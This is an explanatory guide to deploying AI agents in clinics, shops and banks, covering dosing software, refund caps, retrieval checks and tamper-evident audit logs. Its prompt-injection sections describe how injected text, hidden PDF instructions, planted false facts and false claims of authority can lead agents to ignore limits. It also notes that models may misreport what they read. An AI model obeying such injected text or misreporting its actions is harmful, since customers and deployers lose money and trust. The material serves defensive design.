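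The FDA also cleared a plan that lets the company make five kinds of future changes without a new application: adjusting certain default settings, adding new insulins, extending the dosing options within the cleared logic, improving the interface, and adding new ways to enter data. The FDA requires that the updated software pass every automated test, that dosing stay deterministic, and that imported readings exactly match the values a patient would have entered by hand. None of the five categories expressly covers replacing the language model, so the company would have to assess separately whether that needs a new application.

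#### What the design gives up

The main drawback is that the software cannot use judgment in circumstances the plan does not cover. Suppose a patient has a stomach bug and has barely eaten since yesterday. A diabetes nurse could ask her a few questions by phone and suggest a dose for tonight. UpDoc's software can only either follow the plan, or lock and send her to someone else. If the lock was unnecessary, she has lost time and a clinic has an extra call to answer. Clinicians must also set up a plan for every patient, and a new condition would need its own rules. The design would not suit open-ended diagnosis or choice of treatment.

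The language model still poses a risk under this design. Innolitics argues that the main danger is now a failure to extract the right facts and pass them on, rather than an invented dose. For example, a hypothetical patient on 20 units might have a plan that raises the dose when her morning reading is above 130. If she says "one-fifteen" and the software records 150, the calculator applies the rule correctly to the wrong number and raises her dose by up to 4 units. Three such errors in a row would take her to nearly 35 units, unless she reached the clinician's maximum first. Reading the number back to her would catch many of these mistakes, and a connected meter would avoid them.

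Symptoms are harder to protect. If she mentions in passing that she feels "a bit wobbly before lunch" and the model doesn't record a symptom, nothing triggers the lock. A developer can reduce this risk by having the agent ask directly about each important symptom and require a yes or no, but this makes the conversation more tedious.

Steptoe expects each later product to leave a little more of the decision to the model. UpDoc's example will be less useful to the makers of those products, because they will need evidence about the model's own judgment.

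### Limits that hold when the model is manipulated

A successful prompt injection can make the model ignore an instruction such as "never refund more than £50". If the payment software enforces the same limit, the injection does not affect it, because that software reads only the order number and the amount.

Model providers have made such attacks much harder. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, with 1,804 attacks drawn from public competitions. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 6.5% against the previous Fable model. For other companies' models, the lowest rate was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their extra defences against injection, while the other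 models may have had some.

The part of the benchmark most relevant to a shop or a bank is probably the one in which models used tools. No attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded there within 15 attempts. But these were known attacks, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets of them can give "a false sense of security". Anthropic also ran coding tests with an attacker that had learned from the test scenarios themselves. The strongest version of this attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts, and at least once in 38 of 40 scenarios. A filter that inspects incoming content cut the rate to 13% of attempts, but in 36 scenarios the attacker still succeeded at least once in 200 tries. In separate browser tests with Anthropic's full safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of 110 scenarios.

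Few real attackers can practise on the exact system they mean to attack, so 57% is not a forecast for a refund agent. But it shows how much the result depends on the attacker's effort, which a deployer can't control. The deployer also may not know which model is answering. Anthropic's safety filters had rerouted about 64% of the coding requests to an older model, and all the successful attacks came through that model.

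In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, prompt-injection attacks rarely succeeded directly through the chat but succeeded more often through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A shop should therefore worry more about the emails and product reviews its agent reads than about what customers type.

An agent that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. The software developer Willison (2026) describes an assistant that withstood 6,000 prompt injection attempts, but still advises against using agents where an injection "could cause irreversible damage". If those attempts had been a random sample of all attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,000, at 95% confidence. But attackers don't choose at random, and one who finds a method that works will use it again. OpenAI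 conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

The deployer should therefore design each limit as if the attacker were writing the tool calls. In practice, the information that unlocks an action must come from somewhere the model can't write to:

- The order system takes the customer's identity from her login. If the model could supply any customer number it liked, a manipulated agent could open other people's orders.
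- The app shows the confirmation screen itself, with the amount and destination from the actual request, and sends her answer straight to the payment software. A line from the model reporting that "the customer agreed" should count for nothing.
- Staff approve requests in their own system. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the sister model of Fable 5.1, accepts claims of authority it can't verify more readily than an earlier Claude model. A customer who types that the manager has already approved her refund may well convince the model, but the payment software will find no approval on file.

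The agent's read access needs limits as well, because an agent that can see private data and send messages can leak that data without changing any records. The shop should restrict each conversation to the signed-in customer's records and let the agent send messages only to the contact details already on her account. The shop can later check the audit trail to see whether these limits held.

### What a cap does

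Suppose a shop's agent handles 10,000 refunds a month and gets 0.5% of them, or 50, wrong (all figures here are invented). If each refund is capped at £50, those errors can cost the shop at most £2,500 a month, compared with £100,000 if the cap is £2,000.

In an ordinary month the choice of cap might make little difference to the shop. If the wrong refunds are about as large as the others, say £35 on average, the shop loses around £1,750 under either cap. The lower cap saves money in a bad month, for example when a fault in the returns policy affects only expensive televisions.

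A £50 cap also creates work for staff. If a fifth of the requests exceed £50, staff must handle 2,000 a month, which takes 200 hours at six minutes each. A cap of £200 might leave them only 300 requests and 30 hours of work, with a maximum loss of £10,000. Many shops would prefer that compromise, but each should use its own refund records to set the cap, since the best choice depends on how many requests fall just above each possible cap.

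The calculation holds only if the error rate stays at 0.5%, and an attack would raise it. Someone who found a way to make the agent pay false claims could submit 2,000 of them at £50 each and take £100,000 despite the lower cap. The shop therefore also needs to limit the number of refunds per customer and the total the agent can pay in a day. If honest refunds come to about £12,000 a day, a daily limit of £18,000 would leave some room and still stop a large attack within a day. That limit would also block honest refunds in the first week of January, when people return unwanted presents, so someone on duty must have authority to raise it.

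Caps limit the shop's losses, but they don't help a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses. If half of the agent's mistakes were wrongful refusals, the shop would record smaller losses even though its customers were worse off. The shop therefore has to count wrongful refusals separately, and refused customers need a way to reach someone who can pay them.

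## Checking the knowledge the agent answers from

An agent with a cap on refunds can still quote last year's returns policy. The deployer can start checking the agent's knowledge sources before the first test conversation by registering every source, finding and removing duplicates and contradictions, having an expert approve what remains, and screening new documents for planted text. Testers then check whether the search returns the right passages, whether those passages support the agent's statements, and whether the agent declines to answer when no source covers the question. They repeat these tests after any change.

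### How an answer can match its source and still be wrong

Engineers call an answer faithful if the retrieved text supports every claim in the answer. A faithfulness test compares the answer only with that text, so it can't detect that the text has expired, applies to a different product, or was wrong from the start.

*LayerRAG-Bench* (Shams, 2026) contains 240 questions about 80 invented company policies, each with a current and a superseded version. Shams broke one part of the system at a time and tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When the software supplied text from the wrong session, 78% of the answers were faithful to that text but wrong. In one case, the model answered 30 days, the figure in the retrieved text, when the right answer was 45. Reading more carefully would not have helped, because the software had chosen the wrong text.

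A source can also be accurate but not support the answer that cites it. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer in which GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study. The researchers in that study gave people 400 mg to measure how the body processes the drug, and did not examine which dose was safe. A patient who followed the link would have found a real paper that mentioned the same dose.

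### Registering the sources

The register has one entry for every document, database and web page that the agent can use. Each entry lists an owner who must keep the source correct, an authority rank that determines which source prevails when two disagree, a start date and an expiry date.

Suppose an invented British lamp shop cut its returns window for unwanted goods from 30 days to 14 on 1 October 2026. Part of its register might look like this:

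| Source | Owner | Authority rank | Applies to | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns policy, version 4 (14 days) | Head of customer service | 1 | Orders from 1 October 2026 | Review by 1 April 2027 |
| Returns policy, version 3 (30 days) | Head of customer service | 1 | Orders up to 30 September 2026 | 15 November 2026 |
| Help page on sending things back | Blank | 2 | Blank | Blank |
| Customer reviews | Web editor | 4, never a source for policy | Product opinions only | After two years |

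Version 3 stays in use for six more weeks because customers who ordered in September keep their 30 days. If the shop had deleted it on 1 October, the agent would have given those customers the wrong answer. The blanks in the third row are a warning that nobody maintains that page.

Once a source expires, the search should stop returning it. The agent will then decline questions it answered the day before, which is right for an interest rate. For the shop's address, a reminder to the owner is probably enough.

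The dates help only if the search uses them, because an old policy matches the customer's question as closely as the new one does. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) gives the example of a building contract. A question about which concrete to use for a station matches the original 2020 clause and its 2022 and 2024 amendments about equally well, though only the 2024 amendment is in force.

In Shams's test, a search that took each document's status and year into account ranked the required document first for 90% of questions, while the same search without that information did so for 48%. When Shams corrupted the documents' metadata, the figure was 55%, so wrong entries in a register may be little better than none. Every policy in the test had exactly one outdated counterpart, and the gap could be smaller in a store with fewer old versions.

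Each passage should also include its details from the register. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) proposes an assistant for a physics experiment at CERN. In this design, experts give every document a period of validity, and the operator sees the document's identifier, version and timestamp next to the assistant's answer. A reviewer at a shop or clinic could use the same details to spot an answer based on an expired page.

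### Contradictions and approval

Ordinary software can list pages that are nearly identical. Contradictions are harder to find, because two pages can disagree without sharing a sentence. A language model can help by extracting every number, deadline and condition from each document and grouping them by topic. A person can then check each topic that has more than one value. For the lamp shop, "days to return an unwanted item" would show both 30 and 14. There will also be false alarms, such as the separate 30-day legal right to reject faulty goods.

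Leaving the model to sort out the conflict may make its answers worse, though it would be less work. *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) tested five openly available models with standard patient questions on more than 1,000 Australian medicines. The models answered from research abstracts, and their answers were compared with official patient leaflets. Overlap in wording with the leaflets fell by 4% to 20%, depending on the model, when the models were given the most contradictory abstracts available instead of those closest to the question.

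Most of that drop probably came from using less relevant abstracts. The most contradictory set lowered the overlap by only 2% to 6% compared with the least contradictory set, and shared wording is a poor measure of whether medical advice is right. A better reason to resolve conflicts beforehand is that the documents often don't show which of them is in force, so the model can only guess.

Someone who knows the subject should then approve each source, for example a pharmacist for drug information or the head of customer service for returns. *ContextNest* (2026), a specification for managing the documents that agents read, sensibly requires every new document to start as a draft that agents can't see, and allows only a reviewer other than its author to publish it. The software enforces this, so even a senior reviewer can't approve her own work.

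The evidence that such a system improves answers is weak. In a 30-question test, its developers added outdated versions of six documents to a store. Their own method, which selects only published documents, scored 97%. An ordinary keyword search scored 93% with the outdated versions in the store and 90% without them. That difference is one question, so the test was too small to show that old versions make answers worse or that the system prevents this. The lead author's company also develops the system. Approval is still worth having because it makes a named person responsible for the content, though that person can approve something false.

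### Screening for planted text

Many knowledge bases include text from outsiders, such as suppliers' product descriptions, customer reviews and forwarded emails. An attacker can use such text for prompt injection or to plant a false fact.

Early research on planting false facts is largely out of date. In 2024, an attack called PoisonedRAG added five texts per target question to large collections such as Wikipedia, and the models of the time gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The attack requires the ability to add documents to the collection. An approval step makes it much harder to add them to the shop's own policies, but suppliers and reviewers can still add text of their own.

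The shop should therefore keep text written by outsiders in a separate database with the lowest authority rank. The agent may quote this text as opinion but never as policy. Before approving a new document, a reviewer should read it in the form the model will receive, because a PDF can contain white text on a white background and a web page can contain hidden instructions in its code. Software can flag passages that address an AI system or give it orders.

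A filter that detects instructions will not catch a false fact. If a supplier's data sheet wrongly describes a lamp as safe for bathrooms, only someone who checks the safety rating will notice. The shop should also store a hash (a short code computed from a document's contents) for each approved document, so that software can detect any later change.

### Testing the search

Testers need a set of realistic questions for which an expert has marked the passages that a correct answer requires. The usual measure is recall:

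> Retrieval recall = required passages that the search returned ÷ all required passages

Suppose a customer asks whether she can return a lamp she bought on sale if she has opened the box. The answer requires three passages: the returns window, the rule for sale items and the rule for opened boxes. If the search finds only two of them, recall is 67%, but the missing passage may be the one that rules out her return. Testers should therefore also report the share of questions for which the search found every passage needed.

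*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on invented company documents, has two kinds of question worth copying. In one, a newer document supersedes a near-duplicate. In the other, the answer is split across several documents.

The study by Kim and colleagues shows how badly an untested search can perform. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgments on 200 patient and exam-style questions and on answers from two models. Only 22% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. Together, the passages covered 41% of the facts a good answer needed. One search on whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and the smaller of the two models used them in its answer.

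The experts judged 62% of GPT-4o's answers factual with this search, down from 68% without it. The newer GPT-5.4 also did worse on published clinical cases, scoring 5 points lower with the ordinary search than with none. Better search queries and a filter for irrelevant passages cut that loss to 1 point.

These searches covered general medical literature, much of which a strong model has already learned. A clinic still needs retrieval for its own details, such as its opening hours and its protocol for blood tests, which no model has learned. The clinic should test the agent with and without retrieval on each type of question, and drop general sources that make the answers worse.

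### Testing whether the sources support the answer

For the next measure, testers split each answer into single factual statements and look for a retrieved passage that supports each one:

> Share of supported statements = statements that the retrieved passages support ÷ all factual statements in the answers

An answer with seven supported statements out of eight scores 88%, but it may be dangerous if the unsupported one is a dose. Testers should therefore count unsupported doses, prices and deadlines separately. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* similarly argues for checking every claim in a long medical answer.

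Checking an answer's sources takes more than confirming that the links work. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the particular claim, and whether it suits the user and her intended use. It cites SourceCheckup, a test of medical answers, which found that validly linked sources did not always fully support the answers, even when the model used retrieval.

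*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared the model's references on orthopaedic guidelines with the records in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and found 49% fully correct. A typing error counted as much as a wrong paper, which makes the result look worse than it is. But the graders did not check whether the papers supported the claims, so the share of usable citations could still be lower than 49%.

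A deployer can prevent invented references by having its software, rather than the model, create each link from the retrieved passage's identifier. Each link then leads to a real document, though possibly the wrong one. In Kim and colleagues' study, fewer than half of the retrieved passages that the models cited were relevant.

### Testing whether the agent declines

Testers also need questions that no source answers:

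> Correct refusal rate = unanswerable questions that the agent declined ÷ all unanswerable questions

An agent that refuses everything scores 100% on unanswerable questions, so testers must also measure how often it declines questions it could have answered. Suppose the lamp shop's agent declines 184 of 200 unanswerable questions and 40 of 800 answerable ones (invented figures). Its correct refusal rate is 92% and its wrongful refusal rate is 5%. The right balance depends on the subject. A clinic might accept more wrongful refusals for questions about drug interactions than for questions about parking.

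The unanswerable questions should be close to ones that the sources do cover, because almost any agent will decline to discuss an unrelated subject such as football. A question about delivery to Jersey is harder when the delivery page mentions only the British mainland. Another good test is to remove a document temporarily and ask the questions that depend on it. If the agent still answers, it is relying on its training or guessing.

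In a small trial with one model and eight questions, Shams added software that checked the evidence before the model could answer. Shams tested each question under nine conditions, some of which made a correct answer impossible. The system handled all 72 cases safely, compared with 36 without the checks, and declined no question it could have answered. Shams designed both the checks and the faults used to test them, so a real store would probably produce harder cases.

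### What differs in medicine, finance and retail

#### Medicine

Clinical guidelines change, and models retain a mixture of old and new versions. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 721 multiple-choice questions built from real guideline changes. Each question offered the current advice, the outdated advice, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time and the outdated advice 15% of the time.

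Models scored steadily lower on more recent guidelines, with no sudden drop at the date when their training data ended, so a clinic can't assume that a model knows every guideline from before that date. Giving models search tools changed the results by −3% to +14%. A clinic should register the exact guideline it follows, with its issuing body, country and version, and its tests should include questions on recent changes.

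Drug labels, the official documents on a medicine's uses and risks, need similar care because makers revise them when new risks emerge, and because labels differ between countries and between forms of the same drug. A label and a guideline can also disagree without either being wrong, since doctors sometimes prescribe a drug for a use that its label doesn't include. The clinic's pharmacist should decide which source takes priority for each type of question.

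Journals also retract papers, and models often fail to identify them as retracted. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three offline models on 161 well-known retracted articles. The models wrongly described the article as not retracted in 82% to 88% of cases. The opposite mistake was rare, with 55 false claims of retraction among 34,070 sound articles.

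Tools with access to the web did better but still failed often. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles in mid-2025. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, handled eight articles fully correctly, while three tools marketed for research handled none.

The three models in *AI misuse of retracted literature* differed much more. On 93 questions drawn from retracted stem cell papers, ChatGPT relied on retracted work in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind each question, so DeepSeek's low figure may only mean that it seldom found the paper.

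Ret
racted papers are better caught by ordinary software than by the model, because the check is a simple lookup. Crossref, which registers identifiers for academic papers, publishes the Retraction Watch list of retracted papers for free. A clinic's software can compare each paper with that list when the paper is added to the store and every week after that. This won't catch a guideline that relied on a retracted paper, so the clinician who approves the guideline has to check for that.

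#### Finance

A bank's agent should read rates and fees from the system that applies them and use documents only to explain them. Otherwise, when a rate changes, somebody has to update every document that states it that same day.

Sometimes the correct document is an older one. For example, existing holders of a savings account that closed to new customers in 2023 may still earn interest under the old terms. The agent has to look up which product the customer holds and when she took it out, then retrieve the matching version. Eligibility also depends on her circumstances, so tests should check each eligibility rule with customers who barely qualify and customers who narrowly miss.

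#### Retail

Prices and stock can change within minutes, so the agent should get them from a live look-up, not a stored page. Testers can change a price in a test system and immediately ask the agent again. If it gives the old price, it is probably using a stored copy. Returns rules can vary by order date, product type and seller, and a marketplace may have hundreds of sellers with their own terms.

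### How well agents use a large document store

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can complete a customer's request, which measuring search and support separately doesn't show. It uses an invented bank with 698 documents and 97 tasks, such as replacing a lost card, and a language model plays the customer. The average task requires 19 documents and nearly ten tool calls. The agent succeeds only if the bank's records end up exactly right.

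When the researchers released the benchmark in March 2026, the best agent completed 25.5% of tasks. When they gave the agents every document that each task required, the best score rose to 39.7%. Putting all 698 documents into the model's input gave a score of about 12%, which was worse than letting it search.

Poor searches and unjustified assumptions were the most common of the main errors, occurring in about 23% of failed attempts. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, the agent considered only credit cards. In about 4% of failed attempts, the agent believed the customer over the records, for instance when she claimed that the bank had approved a dispute that was still under review.

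The model also affects the search, because it writes the queries. With the same search engine, one model found 57% of the required documents and another found 28%. A deployer that changes its model therefore has to retest retrieval even if the search engine stays the same.

Scores have since doubled. In *τ-knowledge*, an update from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 37.4% with half as many searches per task as GPT-5.2. It completed only 20.6% of tasks in all four attempts. In more recent results from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Qwen3.8 Max scored 51.3%, Grok 4.6 scored 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 50.5%.

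These tasks are deliberately hard, and a bank whose customers mostly ask about opening hours will see far fewer failures. But even the leading agents fail about half of the tasks, which is a good reason to start with a small knowledge store and a few kinds of request.

### The old returns page

On 27 October, a customer of the lamp shop who has changed her mind asks whether she can return a lamp that she ordered on 5 October and received on the 7th. The return window is now 14 days, so she can't. But the old help page is still online, and the agent tells her that she has 30 days. The table shows the result each check would have given in this case.

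| Check | Result | Catches the old page? |
|---|---|---|
| Register | The help page has no owner, start date or expiry date | Yes, if someone follows up blank entries |
| Contradiction search | It finds both 14 and 30 days for unwanted goods ordered in October | Yes |
| Expert approval | The head of customer service approves the new policy but never sees the old page | No, if approval covers only new documents |
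| Screening for planted text | Nobody planted anything | No |
| Retrieval test | The search returns the help page first | Only with an up-to-date answer key and a count of outdated passages |
| Support test | The page does give 30 days, so the answer scores 100% | No |
| Refusal test | A source appears to cover the question | No |

The retrieval test can miss the problem if nobody has updated the expected answer since September, because 30 days still counts as correct. It can also miss the problem if the search returns both pages, because recall is then 100% even though the agent relies on the wrong one. Testers should also count how often the search returns a superseded passage.

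The contradiction search is the most useful check here because it can find the old page on the day the policy changes, before any customer asks. It would also help to block publication of a new version until its owner has listed every page it replaces. Without either measure, the shop's agent could give customers the wrong rule in the chat while a page states the right one, as happened at Air Canada.

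### Repeating the tests

Kim and colleagues advise repeating the comparison with and without retrieval whenever the model, the search, the documents or the intended use changes. Running every test after each small edit would be excessive, so after a change to one document, the lamp shop can run the questions that depend on that document and a fixed set of important ones. A new model or new search settings can affect any answer, so those changes need the full set of tests.

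*RAGWarrant* (2026) describes a system that names and versions each combination of settings and stores it with its results, including recall, support, correct refusals, cost and failure rate. The paper also warns against treating scores from different tools as interchangeable just because they all run from 0 to 1. If the shop changes the tool that grades support, it should regrade the old answers too, or it won't know whether the agent has improved.

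### Combining the stages

Suppose the lamp shop finds that 99% of its sources are right, that the search finds the required passage 95% of the time, and that the agent uses it faithfully 97% of the time (invented figures). Multiplying them gives the share of questions that pass all three stages:

> 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.91

At 10,000 questions a month, about 880 would fail at some stage, though each stage's pass rate looks good by itself. This assumes that the shop measured each stage only on questions that had passed the one before. If it measured each stage on all its questions instead, the share that pass every stage could be anywhere from 91%, if no question fails more than one stage, to 95%, if the failures overlap as much as possible.

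The estimate of 880 customers also assumes that every failure leads to a wrong answer. Some agents will decline to answer when the search finds nothing, and others will answer correctly anyway, so fewer customers may receive a wrong answer.

Two other assumptions could make the estimate much too high. The first is that customers use all sources equally often. If the 1% of wrong sources includes the returns page, and 15% of questions are about returns, then only 85% of questions start from a correct source, and the overall figure falls to 78%. The shop should therefore weight its sources by how often customers need them.

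The second is that each question requires only one passage. If a question requires three, and the search has an independent 95% chance of finding each, the overall figure is 82%. The average task in the banking benchmark needs 19 documents, and at that rate the search would find all of them only about 38% of the time.

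## Recording and auditing tool calls

Good limits and correct sources make mistakes less likely, but an auditor still needs a record of every tool call to find out what an agent did for a particular customer on a particular day. The auditor also needs a way to tell whether anyone has changed that record.

### The record of one call

The harness, the deployer's software around the model, should record tool calls because it can copy the actual request. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

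For the invented shop's $64 kettle refund, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | C-20931 | Which customer's request the call served |
| Time | Sent 10:42:07, result 10:42:09, by the harness's clock | The order of events |
| Versions | The provider's exact model name; prompt 31; refund tool 2.4 | Which other cases may share a fault |
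| Documents retrieved | Returns policy version 7, passage 12, with its hash | Whether the policy was in force |
| Arguments | Order 48213, $64, original card | Whether the agent requested the right refund |
| Result | Accepted, refund R-7719 | Whether the payment system shows the same refund |
| Authority relied on | Signed-in customer; shop's permission for refunds up to $100 | Whether the agent was entitled to act |
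| Customer's confirmation | Screen showing "$64 to card ending 0417", accepted at 10:41:58, used once | Whether she agreed to this exact refund |
| Rule checks | Under the cap: pass. Within 60 days: pass. No earlier refund: pass | Whether the limits worked |
| Human decision | None required | Who approved or changed a request, and what they saw |

The confirmation should cover the exact amount and destination, as *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) recommends for payment approvals. Shah and Kathrotia warn that one approval can authorise several payments when an agent retries a step or restarts after a crash, so the record also needs to show how many times the shop has used each confirmation.

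In long conversations, many harnesses replace the earlier messages with a summary to save space. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which such summaries kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average. If a customer asked for money rather than store credit, the full transcript will contain her request, but the summary given to the model when it made the call may not. The harness should therefore save the summary too.

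These records take little storage. In Shah and Kathrotia's own software, a record averaged 524 bytes and typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond to write. At five records per refund, 40,000 refunds a month would produce about 105 megabytes, plus the text of the conversations.

### From debugging log to audit trail

Most agents produce a debugging log that helps engineers find faults. It can show, for example, that the refund tool timed out 14 times on Tuesday. A customer's lawyer would want to know whether the customer's refund was one of the 14, who approved the version that was running, and whether the shop has edited the log since. A debugging log often has no case numbers or approvals, the system may overwrite it after a few weeks, and the engineers whose work is in question can usually change it.

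An audit trail needs append-only storage, which lets programs add records but not alter or delete them. An administrator may still find a way to alter or delete records, but a hash chain makes such changes visible. The software computes each record's hash from that record's contents and the previous record's hash.

Suppose someone changes the amount in record 501 from $64 to $46, so that the record no longer matches its hash. If they recalculate that hash, record 502 no longer matches, because its hash depends on the old one. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate the hash of every later record. Ojewale and colleagues have published a small program that replays a whole chain and reports the first mismatch.

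Someone with full control of the database could do all that recalculation. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, notes that an auditor can detect such a rewrite only if a copy of the latest hash exists outside the system. The shop could send that hash to its outside auditor every evening. The copy would also reveal whether someone had deleted the most recent records, which otherwise leaves a shorter chain that looks valid. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) can publish such hashes on a public ledger. Shah and Kathrotia report that it detected edited, deleted and reordered records in tests on synthetic data.

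A hash chain can help auditors detect changes to records after the harness wrote them. It can't show that a record was false from the start, or that a call bypassed the harness and left no record.

### An identity-check agent under audit

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a working system in which poor records caused problems. The system checks the identity of people who apply for a consumer credit product in the United States. Staff and fixed rules previously handled about 100 cases a day, and the median case took two to three days.

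In the new system, one agent coordinates others that verify identity documents, fetch credit bureau data, check which bank-transfer policy applies and decide whether the applicant needs extra verification. Other software extracts the necessary fields from the documents and removes or replaces personal details before passing the data to the language model, which never receives the documents themselves.

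About four in five cases now finish the same day. The rest go to human reviewers and take up to a week, so some of those applicants may wait longer than before. Roughly one applicant in nine can't use the system because it requires a working phone number and email address.

The more serious of the two record-related failures began when the compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score. The new policy reached the document store, but nobody had yet approved it for use, so the agent kept following the old policy and put customers through a check they no longer needed. The firm's monitoring missed this, but internal audit found it.

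Requiring approval for new documents, which is otherwise good practice, can therefore keep an outdated one in use. Guda and colleagues suggest that the arrival of an unapproved replacement should itself flag the old policy, and that affected cases should go to a person until someone approves the new version. (Elsewhere they describe the approval step as a remedy introduced after the failure, so the exact sequence is unclear.)

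The other failure was that the tools logged their calls without case numbers, so an auditor who started from a rejected applicant could not reliably find the searches and checks behind the decision. This was also a legal problem, because American lenders must give rejected applicants accurate reasons. The engineers made the case number a required part of every call, which meant changing and retesting every tool. The paper's introduction credits internal audit with finding this failure too, but a later table credits the engineering work on case numbers.

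From this experience they derive five invariants, meaning conditions that must hold in every case:

1. Every action carries the same case number.
2. The agent uses only the tools that its role and task allow.
3. Every decision that depends on a policy uses the version approved and in force at that moment.
4. Only structured fields without personal details reach the model.
5. An auditor can rebuild the whole basis of the decision from the case number alone.

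Software checks these conditions before a decision takes effect, and sends the case to a person if any evidence is missing. It numbers the log entries in each case so that a lost entry leaves a gap in the sequence. It also writes one entry before a tool runs and another afterwards, so a crash in between is visible as a first entry without a second.

Guda and colleagues prove that a case passes this check exactly when all five conditions hold. The proof assumes, among other things, that no call bypasses the checks and that the permissions and policy labels are correct. For example, the outdated policy could have passed if nobody had marked it as retired. A decision can also be wrong even when its record is complete.

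The operational records are confidential, the published code runs only on synthetic data, and the paper doesn't report how many customers the outdated policy affected. Still, people rarely invent failures of their own systems, and both failures could plausibly happen at another bank or clinic.

### Proposed designs and standards

Other designs differ mainly in how much they record. Shah and Kathrotia would record every point where information moves, including summaries, the agent's long-term memory and work it passes to other agents. They compared this with simpler logs on 240 test runs, half of which contained planted faults. The full records exposed 98.3% of the faults, against 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone. The choice of faults favours their design, because several of them, such as a summary that drops a customer's condition, leave no trace in a tool-call log.

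Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, proposes that agents should only suggest actions, and that one central component should check each suggestion against fixed rules and record every acceptance or refusal. Central checking helps when several agents share a limit. In Sterling's example, two agents share a budget of $100,000, but each sees only its own part of the system. One spends $45,000 and the other $60,000, which together exceed the budget. A central component would refuse the second payment. Sterling has applied the design to healthcare billing.

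| Design | Most useful for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues: records of releases, changes and approvals | Showing which version was live and who approved it | Little detail on individual tool calls |
| Guda and colleagues: compulsory case number and completeness check | Rebuilding one customer's case | Calls that bypass the checks |
| Shah and Kathrotia: records of every movement of information | Agents with memory or long conversations | Changes throughout the harness |
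| Sterling: one component that accepts or refuses every action | Several agents that share a limit | It will enforce a badly written rule |

A shop with a single refund agent probably needs the first two designs and an outside copy of the latest hash. It can build on OpenTelemetry, an open format that many companies use to trace software. Shah and Kathrotia found that the format's AI extension covers times, components and call identifiers, but not how often an agent has used an approval or how far it should trust each piece of text, so the shop would have to add fields for both.

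Formal logging standards are close but won't settle these choices yet. ISO/IEC 24970 will set common requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems (StandICT.eu, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*). A separate European standard, prEN 18229-1, is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) connects both to the EU AI Act's logging article and reported in June that neither was final. The project page of DIN, the German standards body, dates the international standard 2026 (*Artificial intelligence*). Its European version is due in June 2027 and prEN 18229-1 in May 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* and *prEN 18229-1*).

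### Privacy and retention

A full log of a clinic's or bank's conversations is a large store of private information. Data protection law requires a deployer to keep no more than it needs, and customers can often ask it to delete their data. But other laws require some firms to keep records for months or years. A hash chain makes this conflict harder to resolve, because deleting a record breaks the chain.

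Systems usually store the conversation separately from the audit record. A hash chain holds case numbers, times, versions, results and hashes, while the conversation is kept in an encrypted store that few people can open. In Kodathala's design, a deletion request clears the encrypted content but leaves the row in place, so the chain can still be verified.

Shah and Kathrotia recommend using a secret key to hash sensitive identifiers. If the hashes were unkeyed, anyone who obtained the log could hash every possible phone number and look for matches. Keyed hashes may still count as personal data while the deployer holds the key.

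Deleting the text of replies weakens later audits. An auditor can still confirm that the agent sent a reply at 10:42, but not whether the reply was misleading. The shop should therefore check its sample of replies before the deletion date, keep the results, and hold the text of disputed cases until the dispute ends. Ojewale and colleagues add that the deployer should record who opens the logs.

### Five audit tests

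Software can do most of the work on some of these tests and very little on others.

| Test | What software can check | What needs a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Was the call allowed? | Login, permissions, caps and daily limits | Cases where the rule itself is unclear |
| Were the arguments right? | Amount against the order, card against the original payment | Whether the customer meant the kettle or the mugs |
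| Did the required steps come first? | Order and times of look-ups, confirmations and approvals | Whether the customer could understand what she confirmed |
| Does the ledger agree? | Every call against the payment system, and every payment against the calls | The cause of each mismatch |
| Did the agent tell the customer what it actually did? | Amounts, dates and reference numbers in the reply | Vague promises, omissions and misleading wording |

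#### Checking the order of steps

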